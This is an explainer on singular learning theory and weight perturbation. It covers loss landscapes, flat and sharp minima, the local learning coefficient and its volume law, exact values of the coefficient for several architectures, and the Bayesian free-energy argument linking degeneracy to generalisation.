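# Singular learning theory and weight perturbation: how the loss landscape around a trained neural network is probed

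## Why do researchers perturb the weights of a trained network?

Researchers change a trained network's internal numbers, or weights, on purpose and measure how its behaviour changes, partly to test claims from singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. The theory makes claims about the surroundings of a trained network, in particular about how many nearby settings would have done almost as well. People with no interest in the theory have also perturbed weights since at least the 1990s, because they suspected that a network that tolerates such changes has learned something simpler and will cope better with new data.

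### Weights, loss and the landscape

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Its weights, or parameters, are the d numbers that training adjusts. The smallest instructive network has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it predicts abx. Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with correct output 2. The loss measures how wrong the network is, and here it is the squared error (ab − 2)².

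The loss landscape of two weights is a surface with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as the height of the ground. Gradient descent, the standard way of training, starts at a point on this surface, then repeatedly computes the slope along each weight and steps downhill. From a = b = 1, the loss is 1 and the slope is −2 along each weight. A step of 0.1 times the slope takes both weights to 1.2 and the loss to 0.31. The next step brings the loss to 0.05, and the weights eventually settle near 1.41 each. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

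The bottom of this landscape is a curved valley floor. Every pair with ab = 2 has zero loss, including (1, 2) and (4, 0.5), so the weights can move along the floor without raising the loss. Degeneracy is this freedom to change the weights while the loss stays the same or nearly the same.

The training loss is the average loss over the examples used in training. The population loss is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, and it is the loss that matters when the network is used. Researchers can't compute it exactly, so they estimate it with the test loss, which is measured on examples not used in training. A network generalises when it does well on such examples.

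### Networks that could memorise, and generalise anyway

The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) describes the classical rule that a model's excess error on new data grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number of training examples. Under this rule, a network with far more weights than examples should memorise its training data and fail on other data.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. One of their networks had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 per training image. With the true labels and no special measures against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. With random labels, the same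 architecture trained the same way again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. The network was therefore large enough to memorise the training set, yet with true labels it found a solution that also worked on new images.

Having many weights does not by itself make a model accurate on new images. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with 269,722 weights to a linear model with 298,369, which took pixel intensities and their pairwise products as inputs. Both fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but the neural network scored 92% on test images and the linear model 49%.

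Many solutions fit the training data but do badly on other data, and they can lie close to the path of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues deliberately built such "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra examples. On a toy problem with two spiral-shaped classes, they found poisoned solutions close to every point they checked along the training path. These had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training ended at 98.5% test accuracy. Fitting the training examples also leaves much of a network's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs.

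Some researchers think "puzzle" is too strong a word. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that any flexible model can generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit. He reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour with a 150th-order polynomial, using a penalty that grows with the order of each term. His argument seems right, but nobody writes such a penalty into an ordinary neural network, so researchers still have to find where the network's preference comes from and how strong it is.

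The architecture may account for much of a trained network's ability to generalise. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies an imaginary learner that draws weights uniformly at random from all the bounded settings that fit the training data. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, explains the data, while the learner uses a larger one of width W and depth D. Then, with high probability, the chance of a wrong prediction on a fresh input is at most of order wdWD/n for n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so as its layers widen, the bound grows much more slowly than the number of weights. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and those settings occupy far more volume than the ones that fit the data but generalise badly. Nobody could run this learner, and SGD does not draw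 weights uniformly, but the proof gives researchers a reason to study how much of the weight space each solution occupies.

### Moving the weights when the map cannot be drawn

The loss landscape around a trained network is hard to map. Mapping the landscape of a network with two weights, at ten values per weight, takes 100 evaluations of the loss. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, it would take 10 to the power 1,649,402. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) explains that a plot can show only a line or a plane through such a landscape. To make one, researchers choose one or two directions and plot the loss as the weights move along them from their trained values.

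Researchers perturb the weights of a trained network to measure the loss landscape around it without having to picture it. They copy the weights, add a change, run the altered network on a fixed set of inputs and record how the results differ from the original network's. The most common change is Gaussian noise, which adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of the curve sets the strength of the noise.

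How much a change raises the loss depends on its direction. In the two-weight network at (1.41, 1.41), adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss by 0.086. Adding 0.1 to one and subtracting it from the other, a change of the same length, raises it by only 0.0001. The effect also depends on the scale of the weights. Adding 0.1 to the second weight alone raises the loss by 0.02 at (1.41, 1.41) but by 0.16 at (4, 0.5), although the network computes the same function at both settings. Li and colleagues therefore scale their random directions to the size of the weights in each part of the network.

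Researchers can measure the effect of a perturbation by the rise in loss or by the change in the network's outputs, which doesn't depend on the correct answers. They usually measure the change in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible labels, where p is the original probability of a label and q is its probability after the perturbation. If the trained network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the perturbed one gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037. Identical outputs give zero. The KL divergence detects changes in the outputs even when the loss stays the same.

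For very small changes, researchers can estimate the effect on the loss with calculus instead of running the experiment. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its entry for two weights is the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other moves. At (1.41, 1.41) it gives a curvature of 8 across the valley and 0 along it, which predicts a rise of 0.08 for the first move above, close to the true 0.086. The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the network's predicted probabilities shift as the weights move. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, describe it as the Hessian of the KL divergence. They also warn that a popular shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", uses the training labels instead of the labels drawn from the network's own predictions that the definition requires,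 and need not capture curvature at all.

Perturbing the weights avoids two limits of curvature matrices such as the Hessian. The first is size, since the Hessian of the network with 1,649,402 weights has 2.7 trillion entries. The second is that zero curvature doesn't show whether the loss is constant in a direction. The function w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum but still rises on either side, whereas a loss that is lowest wherever ab = 2 stays constant along that curve. Distinguishing these cases requires moving the weights a finite distance. Flat directions like these make a network "singular" in the sense used by singular learning theory.

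### Why tolerance of imprecise weights might mean generalisation

The link between perturbation and generalisation goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997). They called a minimum flat if it lies in a large connected region of weights where the error stays about the same, and sharp if its weights need high precision. They based their argument on how many bits it takes to write the weights down.

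To send a weight that lies between −16 and 16, a sender can halve the interval, write one bit to record which half contains the weight, and repeat until any value in the remaining interval would serve. If the weight tolerates an error of 0.5 either way, this takes about five bits. If it tolerates only 1/32, it takes about nine. Over a million weights, the difference is four million bits. In general, if weight i can move by Δᵢ before the outputs change noticeably, the description takes −Σ log Δᵢ bits plus a constant. Up to a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the volume of a box of acceptable weights. A flat minimum, where the weights can move further, therefore takes fewer bits to describe.

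The other half is the principle of minimum description length. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applies it to networks by treating the best model as the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the weights and the remaining errors. Wilson gives a related guarantee. If we fix a code for describing networks before seeing the data, then with high probability the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by no more than about √(C ln 2 / 2n), where C is the length of the network's description in bits and n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, a description of 1,000 bits limits the gap to 0.08, and one of 10,000 bits limits it to 0.26. Writing out 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each gives a limit of 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network with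 no short description may still generalise well, but this bound cannot establish that it does.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged that if every possible target were equally likely, no method could expect to beat one that simply reduces training error. Their argument therefore assumes that simple solutions are more likely in the real world. Because their boxes have sides parallel to the weight axes, they can also miss much of a flat region, as they would in the two-weight network, where the valley runs diagonally at (1.41, 1.41).

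Their first experiment used 200 noisy training points, and the best achievable error was 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten that started from the same weights but were also trained to seek flatness had errors 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The flatness-seeking method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the lower error may have come from flatness or simply from the smaller network.

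A further difficulty is that rescaling the weights, as in the example of (4, 0.5), changes a network's measured flatness but not its function. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, report sharp solutions that generalise better than flat ones, and researchers still disagree about whether flatter solutions generalise better.

### Four kinds of perturbation

Experimenters choose the change to the weights in four main ways, and each measures something different.

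- Posterior sampling moves the weights at random but favours places where the loss is low. The posterior is the distribution over weights that Bayesian inference gives after seeing the data. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, draw samples from a posterior tethered to the trained weights, by means of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps with added noise. The average rise in loss gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient, the exponent that says how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens.
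- Random directions ignore the landscape. The rise in loss at a fixed distance measures typical sensitivity. Alternatively, one walks outward until the loss crosses a threshold, and the distances covered in many directions yield an estimate of volume.
- Worst-case directions look for the most harmful change of a given size. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, and approximate the culprit with a single gradient computation.
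- Removal of parts sets weights or whole layers to zero, or rounds the weights to a few digits, and so measures redundancy. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compress a network until its loss has risen by a set amount and record how much compression it took. Rounding is the closest of all these to the imprecise weights of the 1997 argument.

A network can be robust to random perturbations of its weights but not to worst-case ones, so calling it "robust to perturbation" means little without specifying which kind. In a network with d weights, a random direction has on average only 1/d of its squared length along any given direction. With a billion weights, random noise therefore almost entirely misses a single steep direction that a worst-case search would find. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues,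 2025) reports both effects in language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Random noise below a certain strength left benchmark scores unchanged, while even a small move in the worst direction destroyed every ability tested.

### Two meanings of "basin"

From here on, "basin" means a connected region of weights around a trained solution in which the loss stays below a stated threshold. Other authors use the word for the set of all starting points from which training leads to that solution, which is more clearly called a "basin of attraction".

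A basin defined by a loss threshold can differ greatly from the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. In the two-weight network with a threshold of 0.1, the basin is a thin strip along the valley floor, where a and b are positive and their product lies between 1.68 and 2.32. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches that same stretch of floor from every starting point where a + b is above zero, including (10, 10), where the loss is 9,604.

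Huang and colleagues use "basin" for two different regions. They explain the success of training by the chance of landing in a good solution's basin of attraction, but they measure the volume of the region with loss below 0.1 because it is practical to compute. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses "neighborhood" for the region near the solution and "basin" for all the points that flow towards it. Perturbing a trained network measures only the region near the solution. Where training ends up depends on the basin of attraction and the starting point, so an argument that training is likely to reach a solution because its low-loss region is large also needs evidence that larger low-loss regions have larger basins of attraction.

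## In what sense are neural networks singular?

The size of the low-loss region around a solution depends on the loss threshold, or tolerance. Singular learning theory describes how fast that region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The number of weights determines this rate in classical statistical models but not in neural networks, because some changes to a network's weights have little or no effect on the function it computes.

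### Regular and singular models

Lau and colleagues, following Watanabe, call a statistical model regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different weights always give different predictions, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. For this matrix, being positive definite is the same as being invertible, and it means that moving the weights slightly in any direction changes the predicted probabilities at a nonzero rate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

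A straight-line fit, which models the output as ax + b plus Gaussian noise, is regular as long as the data contain at least two values of x, because any change to the slope or intercept then changes the predictions. The two-weight network, which predicts abx, fails both conditions for regularity. Different weights can give the same function, as (1, 2) and (2, 1) do, and the Fisher matrix is not invertible. For input 1 and noise variance 1, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant, a²b² − a²b², is zero for all weights.

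Failing the Fisher condition is a more serious problem than failing identifiability. The explainer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* derives the classical large-sample formulas by approximating the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl and integrating a bell curve over it. If the bowl is flat in some direction, the bell curve is infinitely wide in that direction and the formulas break down. Having several separate bowls doesn't cause this problem, as long as each one curves in every direction.

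### The volume law

Take a small ball around a minimum w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights inside it whose population loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Watanabe proved a law for losses that are analytic, meaning that near each point they equal a convergent power series. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number from 1 to d. In a regular model, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

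Three losses with two weights show the range. Each has a minimum of zero, and both weights lie between 0 and 1.

- **w₁² + w₂²** is a regular loss. The points with loss below ε form a quarter of a disc of radius √ε, with area (π/4)ε. So λ = 1 and m = 1.
- **w₁²w₂²** is the loss of the two-weight network when the correct output is 0. The loss is below ε when w₁w₂ < √ε. If w₁ is below √ε, every w₂ qualifies, which gives an area of √ε. If w₁ is larger, w₂ can go up to √ε/w₁, and integrating this from √ε to 1 adds √ε · log(1/√ε). The total is √ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.
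- **w₁²w₂⁴** is the loss of a single neuron that multiplies its input by w₂, squares the result and multiplies it by w₁, when the correct output is again 0. The condition is now w₁w₂² < √ε. If w₂ is below ε^¼, every w₁ qualifies, which gives an area of ε^¼. Above that, w₁ can go up to √ε/w₂², which adds ε^¼ − √ε. The total is 2ε^¼ − √ε, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

| Loss | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.00000001 |
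|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.000000008 |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | 1 | 0.19 | 0.020 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the near-optimal weights of w₁²w₂⁴ fill 19% of the square, about 2,400 times the area for the regular bowl. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller also makes the bowl's area 10,000 times smaller, but the area for w₁²w₂⁴ shrinks only by a factor of about 10.

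### Where the degeneracy comes from

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs, passes it through an activation function and multiplies the result by its output weights. Different weights can give the same function for several reasons. Each makes the model singular by breaking identifiability, but they affect λ differently.

Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, so a solution with ten different neurons has that many copies. The copies sit at separate points in weight space, so they don't widen the region around any one solution, and swaps don't change λ. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a precise version of this for networks whose activation function is a power of its input. If the function responds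 to every small change of the weights except those along the symmetries, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group. Swaps don't affect this value because a finite set of them has dimension zero.

The freedom to rescale weights does lower λ. The common activation function ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor, so each neuron has a curve of equivalent settings, like the valley floor ab = 2. Each such curve lowers the ceiling on λ by ½, which is a modest reduction. A network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases has 110 weights, and rescaling lowers its ceiling from 55 to 50.

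Silent neurons can free many more weights. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that if a neuron's output weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value, so a silent neuron with 100 inputs has 100 free weights. The incoming weights matter again once an output weight moves away from zero. Near the point where an incoming weight and an output weight are both zero, the loss behaves like the product w₁²w₂², not like a quadratic bowl in fewer weights. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) describes a ReLU neuron that is silent for another reason. It receives two inputs that are never negative, multiplies both by −1 and subtracts 1, so its sum is always negative and its output is always zero. Its output stays zero under small changes to these values, so all its weights are free, including the output weight.

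Duplicate neurons also lower λ. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their output weights affects the function, so one output weight can grow while the other shrinks by the same amount. If the output weights are also equal, raising one neuron's incoming weight by δ and lowering the other's by δ changes the function only in proportion to δ², because the first-order effects cancel. The squared error then changes in proportion to δ⁴, so the loss rises in this direction but has zero curvature at the solution.

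### Why counting flat directions is not enough

λ is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature if the loss is quadratic in those directions, with a minimum at the point, and constant along the rest. This count can fail when the loss has higher-order terms. At the origin of w₁²w₂², the whole Hessian is zero, so the count gives λ = 0, as it would for a constant loss, but the correct value is ½.

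Another approach is to measure the dimension of the set of weights where the loss is minimal. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) gives the general rule that λ is at most half the codimension of this set, which is d minus the set's dimension. For both w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴, the set consists of two lines in a plane, so the codimension is 1 and λ is at most ½. The first loss has λ = ½. The second has λ = ¼ because it grows as the fourth power of the distance from the line w₂ = 0, so more of the weights near that line have low loss than if it grew as the square.

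The curvature of the loss at a minimum limits the range of λ but doesn't determine its value. If the loss curves upwards in r of the d independent directions, each of those contributes ½ to λ. In the other d − r directions, the loss starts at the fourth power or higher, because a cubic term would take it below its minimum on one side. Each of these directions contributes at most ¼, so λ lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4. Graziani uses this upper limit to show that λ is strictly below its usual value wherever some change to the parameters that isn't a symmetry has no first-order effect on the function.

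The bound λ ≤ d/2 holds because, near a minimum, a smooth loss can't rise faster than some quadratic function. The low-loss region therefore contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε, so the region's volume shrinks no faster than ε^(d/2) as ε approaches zero.

### Why λ is rational and survives a change of coordinates

When the loss is a product of powers of the weights, a weight raised to the power k gives the value 1/k, and λ is the smallest of these values. For w₁²w₂⁴ the values are ½ and ¼, so λ is ¼. The multiplicity m is the number of weights that share the smallest value. For w₁²w₂² both weights give ½, so m is 2.

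Most losses are not products of powers, but in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates, called a resolution of singularities, turns any analytic function into one, up to a factor that is never zero. Changing to the new coordinates u₁, …, u_d scales volume by another product of powers. If the loss contains uᵢ to the power kᵢ and the volume factor contains it to the power hᵢ, then λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, as Kurumadani (2026) explains in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. All the exponents are whole numbers, so λ is rational.

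We can test the formula on the regular bowl w₁² + w₂² by setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), where 1 + v² is never zero, and a small area in the new coordinates corresponds to u times that area in the old ones. So k = 2 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, matching the quarter disc result.

A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change c but not λ or m. Lau and colleagues prove this invariance for the local coefficient. λ therefore avoids the rescaling problem that affects flatness. In the two-weight network with correct output 2, the valley is about four times as sharply curved at (4, 0.5) as at (1.41, 1.41). In the coordinates p = ab and q = a, the loss is (p − 2)² all along the valley, so λ = ½ at both points. However, λ does not measure the valley's width, which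 is part of c.

### A coefficient for each solution

Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes the whole weight space. At small tolerances the most degenerate optimum accounts for nearly all the volume, so the coefficient equals its exponent. Training ends at one solution, which may be less degenerate. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume to a ball around that solution, which must be a local minimum of the population loss. The resulting local coefficient, λ, can differ even within one connected set of minima. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero at both (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), but λ is ¼ at the first point and ½ at the second.

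In a singular model, unlike a regular one, the learning coefficient λ also depends on the data. A neuron that is inactive on one set of inputs may be active on another, so the same trained weights can have different values of λ on different data.

The local coefficient λ can also be interpreted in bits. Halving a small tolerance adds about λ bits to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count, if the count uses the true shape of the low-loss region instead of a box. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², each halving adds exactly 1 bit. Going from 0.0001 to 0.00005 adds 0.24 bits for w₁²w₂⁴, close to its λ of ¼. It adds 0.41 bits for w₁²w₂², which has a λ of ½, because the effect of the logarithm in the volume law fades slowly as the tolerance shrinks. A regular model with a million weights would need 500,000 more bits for each halving.

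### Where exact values are known

Hironaka's theorem guarantees a resolution of singularities, but finding one is rarely practical. An algorithm that always finishes and computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two weights appeared only in August 2026, when Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) published *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. They applied the algorithm to networks that reuse the same weights in each layer and found that adding layers can lower λ. For larger models, mathematicians have had to work out λ one architecture at a time, using each architecture's structure.

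The answer is most complete for **deep linear networks**, which have no activation function and multiply their input by one matrix after another. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their λ in 2024. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that this λ is exactly half the codimension of the set of optimal weights, so they call these networks "mildly singular". If every layer has width 10, there are more than 10 layers and the correct function is zero, λ = 10 × 11/4 = 27.5. With 20 layers the network has 2,000 weights, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 1,000. With 100 layers it has 10,000 weights, but λ is still 27.5. If the correct function is instead an invertible matrix, λ is 50 at any depth, the same as for a single layer. Aoyagi later showed that adding biases raises λ by only half the number of outputs, however many layers there are, and extended the results to networks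 with one hidden ReLU layer.

**Quadratic networks** have one hidden layer whose neurons square their weighted sums. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for them. Let the network have I inputs, O outputs and K hidden neurons. Each neuron has I + O weights, but one direction is lost to rescaling, since doubling the incoming weights and quartering the output weights changes nothing. That leaves I + O − 1 directions that change the function. The network's outputs are quadratic functions of its inputs, and O such functions have O × I(I + 1)/2 coefficients in all, so extra neurons eventually have nothing left to change. Hence

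λ = ½ min( K(I + O − 1), O × I(I + 1)/2 ).

λ is half the dimension of the closure of the set of all sums of K one-neuron functions, which geometers call a secant variety. With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, a network with 10 neurons has 150 weights and λ = 70, slightly below the regular value of 75. From 20 neurons on, λ stays at 137.5, while the regular value rises to 750 at 100 neurons.

The formula holds for typical solutions. It assumes that no neuron has all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights equal to zero, that the neurons are in general position, and that the secant variety has the expected dimension. The formula therefore doesn't cover silent neurons, which are one of the main ways an oversized network can become more degenerate.

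**Three-layer networks** with an input, a hidden and an output layer have exact values in some cases and upper bounds in many more. Cullen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier closed formula for a network with nonlinear activations, but one exists for tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes it for one input, one output and a correct function of zero. With H hidden neurons and s equal to √H rounded down,

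λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2).

When the target function is zero, a tanh network with 100 hidden neurons and 200 weights has λ = 5, whereas a regular model with as many weights would have λ = 100. Tanh is a sum of odd powers of its input, so to output zero, the network must make its coefficients of x, x³, x⁵ and so on vanish. Each of these conditions would add ½ to λ. Small incoming weights make the high powers negligible, but requiring small weights also reduces the volume of weights that fit, which raises λ. For 100 neurons, the best trade-off adds as much to λ as ten conditions would, which gives 5.

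Kurumadani extends this kind of calculation to many smooth activation functions and any number of inputs and outputs, giving an upper bound on λ at solutions where the surplus neurons' weights are all zero. For networks with a single input, Kurumadani also gives a bound at solutions where surplus neurons duplicate a useful one. For tanh with one input and one output, the duplication bound is smaller than or equal to the zero-weight bound when there are up to nine surplus neurons, and the zero-weight bound is smaller when there are more. With more inputs, the bounds can be loose. For example, for a linear network with two weight matrices, even width w and a correct function of zero, the bound is w²/2 but the true value is 3w²/8.

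Singularities can still matter in very wide networks, contrary to a common view. Under some ways of initializing and training such a network, its weights do barely move and it behaves like a linear model. Watanabe compared two ways of training a tanh network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden neurons and 100 outputs when the correct function is zero. If the first layer stays frozen at random values, the model is regular, with a million trainable weights and λ = 500,000. If both layers train, there are two million trainable weights, but λ is at most about 13,737. A target of zero makes every neuron surplus, so this example shows the effect of singularities at its largest.

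The formulas cover networks that are linear or have one hidden layer, and most of them assume that the network can reproduce the true function exactly. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, stacks many nonlinear layers of different types, and nobody has described the set of weights that are optimal for predicting text. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi consider computing λ exactly "generally impossible" in realistic settings. Researchers instead estimate λ for such networks by sampling, and use the exact values from simpler networks to check the estimators.

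### Finite data, finite precision and weight decay

One objection is that exact singularities are too fragile to matter. The volume law is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and small disturbances can change that limit a lot. Graziani notes that λ has its low value in a network like the squaring neuron, with loss w₁²w₂⁴, only if the correct output is exactly 0. If the correct output is 0.001, λ rises from ¼ to ½. Weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, can also remove the singularity. Adding 0.000001(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss w₁²w₂² leaves a single minimum with curvature in both directions, so λ rises from ½ to the regular value of 1. Computers also store weights with a limited number of digits, so no real network can follow the limit to arbitrarily small tolerances.

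The usual reply is that learning happens at a finite tolerance, where near-degeneracy has the same effect as exact degeneracy. Levine explains that in a regular model trained on n examples, the posterior extends to weights about 1/√n away from the best ones. This corresponds to differences in loss of about 1/n, so training on ten thousand examples suggests a tolerance of about 0.0001. At that tolerance, the squaring neuron has a low-loss area of 0.20 when the correct output is 0.001, compared with 0.19 when it is 0. The higher exponent applies only when the tolerance is well below 0.000001. The penalty on w₁²w₂² likewise leaves its area at 0.056, and the regular behaviour appears only below about 10⁻¹². The difference in low-loss area between w₁²w₂⁴ and the regular bowl also remains when the weights are rounded. On a grid of a million weight settings spaced 0.001 apart, about 190,000 have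 a loss below 0.0001 for w₁²w₂⁴, compared with about 80 for the regular bowl.

Weight decay can also be interpreted as a Bayesian prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing the data. In that case it isn't part of the loss and doesn't change λ. Aoyagi proves that λ is the same for any smooth prior that is positive at the solution.

The reply seems right, but it removes some of what made λ attractive. An exponent measured at a finite tolerance need not be rational, and it can change with the tolerance and the coordinates. The constant c also matters again. The shallow bowl 0.0001(w₁² + w₂²) is regular, with λ = 1, yet at a tolerance of 0.0001 its low-loss region covers 79% of the unit square, about four times the area for w₁²w₂⁴. A lower λ guarantees a larger region only once the tolerance is small enough, and the theory doesn't provide that threshold for a given network.

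## Why should a more degenerate solution generalise better?

Watanabe's theory connects λ to generalisation through Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all settings of the weights and predicts by averaging over them, rather than picking one. If two solutions have the same loss, the more degenerate one has more near-optimal settings around it, so it holds more of the probability, and averaging over its surroundings gives better predictions on new data. Watanabe proved versions of both claims, but the proofs don't cover gradient descent or explain why λ should be low for real networks on real data.

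### From volume to free energy

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights w before any data arrive. After n examples, it multiplies φ(w) by exp(−nLₙ(w)), the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the data. Here Lₙ(w) is the training loss, the average negative log probability of the correct outputs. Rescaling the product so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior.

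The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its total weight before rescaling:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. For a region around a minimum w*, the volume law gives a simple formula for the integral that defines the free energy.

1. Take out the best loss. Let L be the loss at w* and K(w) the amount by which the loss at w exceeds it. If we ignore the difference between training loss and population loss for now, the integral is exp(−nL) times ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.
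2. Replace the remaining integral with a volume. The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it. The integral is therefore roughly the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the best. If that volume is cε^λ at tolerance ε, the exact answer is cΓ(λ+1)n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.
3. Take minus the logarithm. This gives F ≈ nL + λ log n, plus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

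If the multiplicity m is above 1, the formula also has a small negative term, −(m − 1) log log n. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the proof for real samples. In that case L becomes the training loss at w*, and chance variation in the data adds a random term that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model λ is d/2, so each weight adds a penalty of ½ log n, as in the classical Bayesian information criterion.

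### Expected error falls as λ/n

The free energy also determines how well the learner predicts. The probability the learner gives to the next example is its total weight after n + 1 examples divided by its total weight after n, so its loss on that example is the increase in F. When n rises by one, nL + λ log n rises by about L + λ/n. This argument is only heuristic, because the terms left out of the formula could change by as much as λ/n. Watanabe derives the same result in a different way, showing that the expected loss on new data is L + λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

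With 10,000 examples, a solution with λ = 20 has an expected excess loss of 0.002, and one with λ = 60 has 0.006. The result holds under several conditions.

- The predictor is the average of the predicted probabilities over the whole posterior. A single best-fitting setting of the weights, which is closer to what training produces, follows a different formula. Its excess loss depends on the largest chance fluctuation anywhere in the set of optimal weights. In a regular model both formulas give d/2n. In a singular model, Watanabe notes, the single best fit does better than the average on the training data and worse on new data.
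- The prior must be smooth and positive at the optimal weights. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the Fisher information matrix, is zero at singularities. With that prior λ is at least d/2, and the advantage of degeneracy disappears.
- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights lie in a bounded region, and the loss is analytic.
- The loss must also satisfy a variance condition, which limits how much the log probabilities can vary between examples at weights that are nearly optimal. It holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly. It can fail for a singular model that cannot, and the free energy then behaves differently.
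- The number of examples goes to infinity while the model stays the same size.

These theorems are narrower than the claim that degenerate solutions generalise better. L is the population loss, so two solutions with the same L would do equally well on new data if the learner could use w* exactly. λ measures how much worse the learner does because it has to locate w* from n examples. A network that has memorised its training set has a high population loss, so with enough data the term nL rules it out whatever its λ.

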